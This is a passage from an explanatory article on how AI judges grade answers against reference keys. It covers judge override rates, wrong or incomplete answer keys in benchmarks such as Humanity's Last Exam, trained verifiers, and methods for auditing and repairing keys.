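The reasoning versions made fewer errors of both kinds. But with random swaps, the reasoning version of the 4B model accepted far more answers that contradicted the reference than the ordinary version did. Lee and colleagues report only the gap for GPT-4o's prompts, so their results don't show how asking for reasoning affected each kind of error.

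### Hiding the question

Leaving the question out of the prompt might stop the judge from forming a belief about the answer, but only if a program first cut the response down to its final answer. Candidate answers often repeat the question, so a judge that reads "Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Bing Russell" can object without having seen the question.

One experiment compared grading with and without the question. In *Climate Finance Bench*, Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) had AI systems answer 330 questions about companies' sustainability reports. Human graders marked each answer correct, incomplete or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer written by analysts. Llama 3.1 8B then graded the same answers against the same references. It gave the same label as the human grader 50.0% of the time without the question and 54.2% with it. If "correct" and "incomplete"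 count as one label, agreement was 82% without the question and 85% with it.

The 4.2-point difference is only 14 answers, which could easily be chance. It also measures agreement with people, not belief dependence, because nobody checked what Llama believed about each question. A small model is unlikely to have firm beliefs about one company's emissions targets, so there was probably little belief dependence to remove. The experiment doesn't support hiding the question, but hiding it might still help on well-known facts.

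A judge that sees the reference and the candidate's answer but not the question can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The SimpleQA prompt gives the example of a question that asks in which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* two characters marry. The key is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding", and the judge needs the question to know that either the number or the title is enough. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the task is to simplify an expression. A candidate that returns an equivalent but unsimplified expression has failed, yet a judge that sees only the two expressions has good reason to accept it.

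Replacing the judge made a larger difference than restoring the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which saw the question, gave the same label as the human grader 68.7% of the time, but it marked 54 of the 174 correct answers as incomplete or incorrect. Many questions called for a description instead of a single figure, and it is hard to decide whether such an answer is complete, even for a judge that follows the reference.

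### Letting a program decide first

When a program grades an answer by comparing its text with the key, an AI judge's beliefs can't affect the verdict. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, used this approach to label model answers as correct or incorrect. For school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they told the models to end with a line containing only the number or option letter. A program extracted that line and put it into a standard form, and an AI judge compared meanings where needed.

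Simple matching fails when a candidate writes "0.5" and the key has "1/2". A free program called math-verify avoids this by reading both as mathematics and checking whether they are equivalent. Yan and colleagues tested it on 2,000 answers, half of them correct:

| Type of answer | math-verify | GPT-4o with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 85.6% | 94.8% |
| Expressions | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 96.8% |
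| Text | 51.6% | 90.8% |

A program that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, so math-verify is almost useless for text. This is unsurprising, since it was built for mathematics. A simple letter match would do better on multiple choice if candidates give their letter in a fixed place.

Usually, the program accepts the answers it can match to the reference, and the judge grades the rest. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge falsely rejects 10% of the correct answers and falsely accepts 10% of the wrong ones. If the judge graded every answer, it would make 60 false rejections and 40 false acceptances. If the program first accepts 450 of the correct answers, only 150 correct answers are left for the judge, and it falsely rejects about 15 of them. In practice it would reject somewhat more, because correct answers that don't match are harder to recognise. It would still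 make 40 false acceptances, because it grades all 400 wrong answers.

Matching first therefore helps with a judge like GPT-4o, which overrides the reference mostly to reject answers that match it. It does little about a judge that accepts mistakes it shares with the candidate. To catch those mistakes, the program must also reject answers that don't match. It can do this safely when the two answers leave no room for interpretation, such as two option letters or two whole numbers in the same unit. If the key gives the price of the coat as 198 euros and the candidate's final line gives 200, the program can reject the answer without asking a judge that might accept it.

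The program also makes errors. Liu and colleagues point out that evaluators have to write new matching rules for each task, and that a program often fails because it extracts the wrong part of a response. A person should read a sample of the program's rejections before relying on them.

### Models trained to compare answers

When a program can't check an answer, an evaluator can use a *verifier*, a model trained specifically to decide whether a candidate answer matches a reference. CompassVerifier is a family of verifiers with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

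To train it, Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models. They first discarded the answers that three small judges all graded the same way, since these were too easy to be much use for training. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest several times with different prompts. Answers on which its verdicts agreed became training data, and people labelled most of the others for a test set.

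They added two kinds of examples aimed at known weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference formulas in equivalent forms, and an algebra program checked the equivalence. Experts also went through 5,000 graded answers, recorded why judges had gone wrong, and turned the common reasons into templates for new examples. Together, these raised the 7B model's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5%.

On Liu and colleagues' test set, the 3B model judged 85.0% of answers correctly, GPT-4.1 81.1% and GPT-4o 76.4%. This comparison favours the trained model because the test set consists largely of answers on which general-purpose models had disagreed, and the models had to give their verdicts without reasoning first.

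Yan and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison. Their ordinary set is the 2,000 answers described above. For their hard set, they had five AI judges grade about 1.45 million answers and selected 1,000 on which the judges split three to two. Of these answers, 709 are wrong. The table includes xVerify, an older family of trained verifiers, but leaves out the five judges because this selection limits their average accuracy on the hard set to about 60%.

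| Grader | Ordinary set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| math-verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify 0.5B | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 91.8% | 85.9% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |

On ordinary answers, the best general-purpose models did slightly better than the trained verifiers. On the hard set, GPT-4o barely beat a grader that rejects everything, while CompassVerifier 7B was well ahead. But gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose reasoning model from 2025, matched the largest CompassVerifier on the hard set. An evaluator who uses a strong current model as the judge would probably gain little accuracy by switching to a trained verifier.

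Training makes the most difference for very small models. Llama 3.2 1B did worse than chance on the ordinary set even with the reference, and about the same without it. The smallest xVerify model, with half as many parameters, was right 82.5% of the time.

These benchmarks measure how well a grader compares answers when the reference is correct. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject a list of values because it is in a different order from the key, or an equation because the candidate hasn't simplified it. GPT-4o graded only 78.1% of equations correctly. A judge can make mistakes like these without having any belief about the answer.

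Neither benchmark swaps references or sorts questions by what the grader believes, so a high score doesn't show that a verifier defers to the reference. Training on comparisons may teach a verifier to ignore its own beliefs, or the verifier may still rely on beliefs it kept from the model it was built from. Evaluators should run the swap test on trained verifiers too, to find out which is true.

### Training a judge with references

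Researchers have trained judges to use references since at least 2023. For JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to about 100,000 questions, once with a reference and once without, and trained smaller models to reproduce its judgments.

They found that a judge trained without references can get *worse* when it receives one. In a test with a 7B model and 3,500 training examples, they measured how often the judge agreed with GPT-4:

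| Training | Graded without references | Graded with references |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| With references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| With references randomly left out | 76.9% | 80.4% |

The judge trained without references also became more biased towards whichever answer came first when it was given a reference. Leaving references out of only some training examples produced a judge that could grade with or without them. Agreement with GPT-4 isn't the same as accuracy, although Zhu and colleagues checked and corrected the test labels by hand. Current general-purpose models handle references far better, but anyone who trains their own judge should still make the training examples look like the prompts it will receive.

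None of this training specifically teaches a judge to set its beliefs aside. Lee and colleagues proposed but did not test training on examples where the right verdict requires following a reference that contradicts what the model believes. The two pairings with a swapped reference would supply such examples, but training on only one of them could simply make the judge more lenient or more strict.

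An evaluator who tries this should test the trained judge on new questions, including some that it gets wrong without a swap, because it might have learned to recognise absurd references while still overriding ordinary ones. Successful training would also make the judge more likely to follow a mistaken key.

### What to try first, and what it costs

The measures below are ordered roughly by the resources they require, from least to most. The evaluator can stop once the judge rarely enough for the task accepts answers the reference contradicts or rejects answers it supports.

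1. **Keep the question in the prompt and add a direct instruction to follow the reference.** This takes a few sentences. Checking the effect on 300 questions, with all four pairings and both versions of the prompt, takes 2,400 gradings.
2. **Ask candidates for a final answer in a fixed form and let a program settle the clear cases.** Someone has to write and check rules for each type of answer, which may take a few days. The program costs almost nothing to run, and it reduces the number of answers the judge has to grade.
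3. **Switch to a reasoning model, or ask the current judge to reason first.** Yan and colleagues note that producing a verdict can take about as much computing as producing the answer. A majority vote multiplies that by the number of verdicts, and for GPT-4o it clearly improved on a single reasoned verdict only on SciQ with plausible swaps.
4. **Use a trained verifier.** This makes most sense for millions of answers, or for data that can't leave the evaluator's own machines. The evaluator needs hardware to run it. Speed depends heavily on whether the model explains itself: on a single graphics processor, JudgeLM's 7B model took 24 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs without explanations and 6 hours 40 minutes with them.
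5. **Train a judge on conflicts.** Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on GPT-4's judgments alone, and training on conflicts also requires people to check the swapped examples. With no measured benefit to set against that cost, it should come last.

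## When the reference is wrong

One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The benchmark's reference answer uses the right formula but drops a minus sign, so it gives the area as 0 and wrongly explains that the three points lie on a line. The two sides that meet at (0, 0) are perpendicular, with lengths √2 and 3√2, so the area is ½ × √2 × 3√2 = 3. A judge that follows this reference marks every correct answer as wrong.

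This was one of the 15 faulty references that Krumdick and colleagues found among the 40 that GPT-4 had written. Human checking helps, but it doesn't remove every error. Experts verified each answer in Krumdick and colleagues' own finance key at least twice, but it still contains an arithmetic error. In the follow-up to the loan-to-value question, the key gives $183,160,000 divided by $550,750,000 as 33.24% instead of 33.26%. The error is harmless because both figures round to 33%.

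### How often answer keys are wrong

Recent audits of difficult benchmarks have found far more serious problems. Several examined Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that published evidence directly contradicted 29% (±3.7) of the answers, as quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a somewhat lower error rate for physics, with 16 of 99 reference answers incorrect or physically impossible.

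FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the benchmark. HLE's organisers wanted questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong key easily meets that requirement. The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, which gave them little chance of catching wrong keys.

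In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed every question in the HLE benchmark. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revised questions had faults only in the worked explanation, which most graders never see. But only about half of the reference answers to the revised and uncertain questions were valid, so roughly a third of all the answers in HLE were wrong or impossible to verify.

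A benchmark's owner can badly underestimate how many of its problems are faulty. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and repeated that figure in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. After an AI-assisted review, it released *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

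Benchmarks of practical tasks also contain errors. *OptiMind* (2025) covers problems in which a model turns a business description into an optimisation program. It found errors in 50% of the test questions in one benchmark and 41% in another. It also compared its corrections with another team's cleaned version of the first benchmark and found five remaining issues.

Only some of these faults are wrong references. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* distinguishes wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a program that rejects "$4.00" because the key has "4". The figures for FrontierMath and the optimisation benchmarks mix several kinds of fault, so they are upper limits on the share of wrong answers in the key. The questions in these benchmarks are also unusually hard. A key for school arithmetic should have far fewer wrong answers, though an evaluator can't know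 how many without checking a random sample.

#### What the errors do to scores

Zhai and colleagues graded seven models on the original and corrected versions of HLE. Scores rose by 8 to 12 points on the full text-only set, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52% on those questions and from third place to first.

On the full set, however, the corrections didn't change the order of the seven models, except to break a tie. The gaps between them changed, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 shrinking from 15.5 points to 11.8. This is one benchmark, but it suggests that a faulty key can still correctly rank models that are far apart while giving a poor estimate of how good each one is.

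### What a judge does with a wrong reference

Krumdick and colleagues had their five judges grade single answers with subtly wrong references, and again with random references taken from unrelated questions. The table shows the judges' average agreement with human graders.

| Reference in the prompt | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 |
| None | 0.46 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
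| Human-written and correct | 0.69 |

A slightly wrong reference did much more harm than an irrelevant one, because an error like one lost minus sign in a worked solution is not obvious to the judge. A judge can see that a paragraph about leases has nothing to do with a question about a triangle, so it falls back on its own belief and grades about as well as with no reference. (The difference between 0.46 and 0.50 is too small to suggest that irrelevant references help.)

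With wrong references, the judges made few false acceptances and many false rejections, as expected if they follow the reference. A wrong reference contradicts the correct answer and most wrong answers, since few candidates will have made exactly the same mistake. A judge that follows it therefore rejects nearly everything. The low false acceptance rate is not evidence of good grading, because the judge rejects wrong answers for failing to match a reference that is also wrong.

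A judge that followed the reference perfectly would have rejected almost every answer, and its kappa would have been close to 0. The judges scored 0.21 because they still accepted some correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues read these verdicts and found that most were plain errors of reasoning. For example, a judge would claim that the reference and the candidate agreed when they didn't, which is an unreliable way to reach the right verdict.

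Later models are also vulnerable. The altered references in *Judges Follow the Reference* cut the judges' AUC on two benchmarks from at least 0.92 to between 0.43 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance.

#### A justified override

In a few cases the judge did identify the error. GPT-4o did so when grading Phi-4's answer to a question about the difference between an annuity (an insurance product that pays a regular income) and an IRA (an American retirement savings account with tax advantages). The reference had swapped the two definitions, and Phi-4 had defined both correctly.

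GPT-4o's prompt stated that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o first compared the two texts, as instructed, and noted that they disagreed about annuities. It then wrote that the reference's description fitted an IRA better, that the reference was also wrong to call IRAs insurance products, and that, contrary to the reference, IRAs do have contribution limits. It concluded that the reference contained significant inaccuracies and marked Phi-4's answer correct.

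Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o do this several times, but they never saw the other four judges do it. GPT-4o was also one of the models most prone to override references in the swap tests, so the same tendency may explain both results.

### When overriding pays

A reference protects against the judge's mistakes only if the judge follows it, but a judge that follows it repeats every mistake in the key. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from competition mathematics. The problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 correctly answered that the solutions are all pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), which include infinitely many pairs missing from the key, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 mini, a capable judge instructed to treat the reference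 as correct, marked the answer wrong.

Whether a judge should be free to override depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of references that are wrong, h the rate at which the judge overrides wrong references, and f the rate at which it overrides right ones. Assume for now that obeying a wrong reference always gives a wrong verdict and overriding it always gives a right one. Out of N verdicts, overriding then rescues e·h·N and spoils (1 − e)·f·N, so it pays only when

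e·h > (1 − e)·f

Suppose 5% of references are wrong and the judge overrides half of those. In 1,000 verdicts, 50 references are wrong, and the judge corrects 25 verdicts by overriding them. The other 950 references are right, so the gain is cancelled if the judge also overrides 25 of those, or about 2.6%. The table gives this limit on f for other values.

| Share of wrong references (e) | h = 25% | h = 50% | h = 80% |
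|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 15% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 14.1% |
| 30% | 10.7% | 21.4% | 34.3% |

Almost any unjustified overriding of a carefully checked key does more harm than good, but when the key is as poor as the one for HLE's chemistry and biology questions, a judge could override it wrongly quite often and still improve the grades.

The real limit on f is usually stricter, because the judge will reject a wrong answer even if it follows a wrong reference, unless the answer repeats the reference's mistake. If only 40% of candidate answers are correct, overriding half the wrong references corrects about 10 verdicts in 1,000 instead of 25, and f has to stay below about 1.1%.

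#### What the rates might be

There is little direct evidence on f in ordinary grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one error, an override. The error involved a vague question about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat*. The candidate answered a different reading from the one the reference assumed, and the judge accepted the answer from its own knowledge. One in 30 is 3.3%, just above the limit of 2.6%, but a sample this small is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

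The value of h is no easier to guess. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews studies in which models received misleading information, such as false earlier scores or corrupted tool outputs. Models often followed it, but the extent depended on the task and the form of the information. To measure h, an evaluator has to plant realistic errors in some verified references and count how many the judge catches.

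The two rates also tend to move together. Prompting the judge to question the key raises both, and telling it to follow the key lowers both. Only a more knowledgeable judge can be expected to have a higher h and a lower f.

Take the extreme case of a judge that overrides whenever its own answer differs from the reference. If it answers a share s of the questions correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the key's, then h = s and f = 1 − s. Putting these into the condition above gives

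s > 1 − e

To justify overriding the key, the judge has to be more accurate than the key. If 5% of references are wrong, it would have to answer more than 95% of the questions correctly, and then the evaluator would hardly need a key. On the corrected HLE, the best of Zhai and colleagues' seven models solved 48% of the questions, well below the accuracy of even the benchmark's original key. Newer models will come closer, and some may already be more accurate than the key on benchmarks with many key errors. But a high error rate in the key is not enough to justify overriding it, because key errors are most common on hard questions, which the judge is also most likely to get wrong.

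### Three policies

An evaluator can tell the judge to always follow the reference, allow it to override the reference, or have it follow the reference in its verdict and report any disagreement separately for a person to check. Krumdick and colleagues' human graders used the third approach and had a notes box for any errors they found in the reference.

Here is how the policies compare over 1,000 verdicts when 5% of references are wrong and h is 50%. The earlier simplifying assumptions still apply, and we assume the person who checks the reports is always right.

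| Policy | Wrong verdicts if f = 2% | Wrong verdicts if f = 4% | Reports to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 50 | 50 | none |
| Allow overrides | 44 | 63 | none |
| Defer and report | 25 | 25 | 44 or 63 |

Letting the judge override the reference helps only a little when f is low and hurts more when f is high, and the evaluator seldom knows which applies. If the judge instead reports its disagreements, a person can review them. The 25 errors that remain after review are those where the judge did not report a wrong reference. If nobody reads the reports, the grades are the same as if the judge had always deferred to the reference, and the only difference is the extra text.

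Adding more models also doesn't add much reading. A wrong reference affects every candidate that answers the question, so correcting it once fixes all their verdicts. If 20 models answer the same 1,000 questions, many of the reports will concern the same references.

Another argument against overriding the key is that it can be unfair to some candidates. A judge that overrides the key tends to favour models like itself, whereas a judge that defers to it applies the same mistakes to every candidate. Two policies that make 50 errors each can therefore differ in fairness.

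Always deferring to the key is right when the key defines the correct answer, as house rules do. Allowing overrides makes sense if the key is known to be poor, nobody can check it, and tests on a sample show that the judge's overrides are usually justified. For most other grading where truth is the standard, deferring and reporting is better.

A judge needs a place in its output to report that the reference looks wrong. Ballon and colleagues found 61 problems that had lost their diagrams. For 28 of them, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong because its format allowed only a verdict on whether the answer matched the key. Ballon and colleagues recommend grading schemes that allow for uncertainty and abstention. An evaluator could sensibly ask for the verdict first, then ask whether the reference looks wrong and why, so that the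 objection can't influence the verdict. None of these experiments tested that order, so the evaluator should check that the extra question doesn't change the verdicts.

### Repairing the key

Candidates' answers, like the judge's reports, can help identify suspect references. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question on statistics exams that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. Most of the other questions they reviewed were hard, or depended on an image or another question.

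Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, separate hard questions from badly keyed ones more systematically. On a hard question with a correct key, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it *less* often. They describe the chance that a model matches the key by

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The value c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. They fit the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the question if the fit with d = 0 is better.

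The test used 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. Ranking questions by how many of the 114 models disagreed with the key gave only 73.5%, while counting only the ten strongest models gave 91.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from relying on the strong models, which an evaluator can do without fitting any curves. GPT-5.4 decided which labels counted as wrong by combining the opinions of several strong models, so the 95% is partly a measure of how far strong models agree with each other.

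A person then has to settle each flagged question. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, is a good model for this step, although programming tasks use tests instead of reference answers. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They formed their own judgment from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis, and they escalated disagreements. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 broken.

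Adapted to an answer key, the procedure looks like this:

1. Collect the questions that the judge reported, those where several strong candidates give the same answer against the key, and a random sample of the rest.
2. Have someone who knows the subject answer each question before seeing the judge's objection.
3. Correct the reference if it is wrong. If the question itself is broken, repair it or remove it for all candidates. If experts can't settle it, set it aside, as Zhai and colleagues did with their 689 uncertain questions.
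4. Grade every candidate again on the changed questions, and publish the new key under a new version number.

Some unanswerable questions are still useful. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes questions that require medical calculations no one could do from the patient notes supplied. It suggests keeping these questions and changing the reference to "N/A", so that a model gets credit for recognising that it can't answer.

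The old, wrong references are also worth keeping, because a model that matches many of them may have been trained on the answer key. Land and Bikel found that most models trained to score other models' answers matched the wrong labels about 38% of the time, but one, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78%. They think the most likely explanations are training on the benchmark's data and excessive tuning towards it.

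The random sample in the first step is meant to catch wrong references that the models agree with. An evaluator who investigates only disagreements corrects only the references that lower models' scores, so the scores will tend to rise with every revision, whether or not the increase is warranted.

### Why shared mistakes make a poor auditor

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the candidates will miss those mistakes when they also appear in the answer key. If GPT-4 had made the same mistake with the triangle when judging as it did when writing the key, it would have found nothing wrong with an area of 0. When the auditor is related to the model that wrote the key, an audit that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that the key is correct.

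If the key is right, the judge reports an error that doesn't exist, and the candidates' answers seem to confirm it. In an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), models often agreed on an answer that contradicted a correct key. The researchers flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer against the key. An automated verifier examined about 1,000 of these flags and found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%, with most of the rest uncertain.

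These figures connect directly to the condition for overriding. The share of disagreements in which the key is really wrong is

e·h / (e·h + (1 − e)·f)

and this exceeds one half exactly when e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f. Overriding pays, in other words, only if the judge is right in most of its disputes with the key. Replacing the cybersecurity key with the models' majority answer would have corrected 238 references and spoiled 653. Land and Bikel's 200 most suspicious questions would pass the same test easily, if their labels are right.

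Asking a second model to confirm the first one's objections helps less than it seems to, for the same reasons that limit panels of judges. The number of confirmed errors can also vary widely depending on which models are asked and how many must agree. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. They should disagree less about factual keys, which are less a matter of opinion than preferences are.

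A model's stated confidence can't replace a check either. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents an auditing tool that labels a defect "Confirmed" when the model estimates at least a 0.8 probability that it is right. The tool's developers warn that these labels are not calibrated probabilities and that experts still have to review the findings.

A model auditor is most useful when it produces something a person can verify without trusting it, such as the line where a minus sign disappears, a passage from a published source or a short program that recomputes the answer. For the competition problem, the judge only needs to give the pair 9 and 2. Anyone can confirm that 9 × 2 − 1 is 17, that 81 + 4 is 85, and that 17 divides 85, which shows that the key's list of four pairs is wrong.

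## When the reference is incomplete or only one of several good answers

Even when everything in a key is true, candidates can lose credit they deserve. One trivia dataset includes a question about where in Australia Dame Edna Everage, a comic character, comes from, and the key lists only Moonee Ponds. "Melbourne" is also correct, because Moonee Ponds is a suburb of Melbourne, but the judge needs some knowledge of geography to recognize this.

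References can leave a good answer unsettled for different reasons:

| Problem | Task | Reference | Another good answer | What the judge has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key omits an answer | Say where Dame Edna comes from | Moonee Ponds | Melbourne | Whether Moonee Ponds is in Melbourne |
| The question is ambiguous | Say who made the song "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" | Lee Hazlewood, who wrote it | Nancy Sinatra, who sang it | Whether "made" can mean "sang", and who sang it |
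| Many outputs are acceptable | Summarise a news article | One editor's summary | A summary that picks other facts | Whether the article supports those facts |

A judge that treats every mismatch as an error will reject all three of these good answers. If it decides for itself whether they are good, its verdict depends on its own beliefs, as it would without a key. Telling the judge to defer to the reference is good advice when the key is complete, but here it makes false rejections more likely.

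### Answers the key leaves out

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared several ways of grading short answers to factual questions. A program that required an exact match with the key accepted none of 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of 115 correct ones. A looser program, which accepted any response that contained a reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones.

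An AI judge can recognise a paraphrase of a reference answer, but it can't match a correct answer to a key that omits it. On 624 answers, a judge with the references made 5 false acceptances and 66 false rejections, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with the key is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, while a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

Retrieved facts help with the mismatches. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that the dataset's labels marked wrong but that their own annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

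They then built a grader called FactForm, which consults the evidence in a fixed order:

1. A model writes Wikipedia search queries from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note. It never sees the candidate answer, so a wrong answer can't steer the search towards text that seems to support it.
2. The judge compares the answer with the references. A match earns full credit unless the answer also contains a false statement about the thing asked.
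3. If the answer doesn't match, the judge checks whether the note supports or contradicts it.
4. If the note doesn't settle the matter either, the judge may use its own knowledge, but an unlisted answer can then earn only about three quarters of the credit.

Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of them without seeing the references. By their estimate, about 30% of the answers labeled wrong in the dataset were factually correct. The table gives the average credit, from 0 to 1, that each grader wrongly gave or withheld.

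| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Judge with references | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Judge with references and note | 0.006 | 0.184 |
| FactForm without the note | 0.059 | 0.115 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

The note made the ordinary judge less likely to accept wrong answers, but hardly reduced how often it rejected correct ones. That judge received the note and the references as one body of evidence, with no rule for answers that only the note supported. FactForm has such a rule, which may be why it made better use of the same facts. Without the note, FactForm's judge had to rely on its own knowledge for every answer that wasn't on the list, and it gave less credit to correct ones.

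Retrieved facts can also cause grading errors when the key is complete. In one example, the question was which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale, and the key's answer was 8. In the note, a gale loosely spanned forces 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted 9. Feng and colleagues concede that plain matching is hard to beat when the references are complete and current. FactForm also cost about 0.34 cents per answer, four times as much as a judge with references alone.

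The improvement may also depend on the judge model. The results above come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the reference-only judges on the 285 labelled answers that all of them scored. Those were the less contested answers, though, because Terra had declined to grade many of the others from references alone.

### Questions with more than one reading

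*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* shows how much a score can depend on which reading the key assumes. It used 1,832 questions that people had typed into Google, 58.5% of which had more than one annotated reading. The researchers graded the same model answers against the answer to one randomly chosen reading, and again against the answers to every reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1% with the first key and 75.6% with the second.

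All six models tested lost between 22% and 24% of their correct answers under the narrow key. Their ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst shrank from 43 points to 34. The broad key is probably too generous, since it also lists the population density for a question about the population of Venice.

The *Cat in the Hat* case, in which the judge overrode the reference, came from the same dataset. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference named the actor who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate said it took the question to be about the characters and explained that they have no names. The judge accepted this answer, even though the prompt told it to treat the reference as authoritative regardless of its own knowledge.

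The researchers counted this as the judge's error but found the candidate's answer hard to fault, since it was correct under the more obvious reading of the question. The reference answered a different question, so it didn't contradict the candidate. The judge can't determine whether the candidate's reading was reasonable by following an instruction to defer to the reference, so it had to either reject a good answer or use its own knowledge.

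The best fix is usually to rewrite the question. When the researchers asked explicitly for the intended reading, Gemini's score rose from 59.1% to 68.7%. Qwen 3 8B barely improved, from 33.1% to 33.7%, apparently because it didn't know the answers. Rewriting also helps distinguish models that misread a question from models that can't answer it.

If the evaluator wants to keep the questions as people typed them, the key can list one answer for each reasonable reading, and the judge can accept any of them. Under the researchers' prompt, a listed answer counts only if the candidate gives it as its main claim, not as a passing mention. Letting candidates write more than one sentence also helps. In four of five examples, a model limited to a single sentence dropped the words that showed which reading it had chosen.

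### A reference summary beside the article

Listing every good summary of a text is impractical. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested the effect of using a single reference for summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash read 632 sentences from summaries of news articles and flagged the ones it judged wrong. Human annotators had found errors in about half of the 632 sentences. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were faulty.

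| What the judge saw with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| A human-written reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference was no better than giving it neither the reference nor the article. Adding the reference to the article erased 82% of the precision gained from the article. The researchers think the judge treated a sentence as unsupported when the reference didn't cover it, even if the article did. They suggest the judge relied on the reference because two short summaries are easier to compare than a summary and a long article, but they didn't test this.

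The extra flags appear to have been no better than random. On balance, the judge with both texts flagged about 56% of the faulty sentences and 57% of the sound sentences that the article-only judge had not flagged. Two repeats gave nearly the same scores, but all the runs used the same dataset and the same judge.

#### Why single-answer questions differ

The same study found the opposite on questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was higher with the reference (0.919) than with the relevant source knowledge (0.852), and lowest with neither.

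The reference did better than the source partly because the correct answers in this test repeated the reference, so the judge could accept them by recognising the same words. It wrongly flagged 4.4% of them with the reference, compared with about 15% with the source. Real candidates word their answers differently, so matching words would help the judge less.

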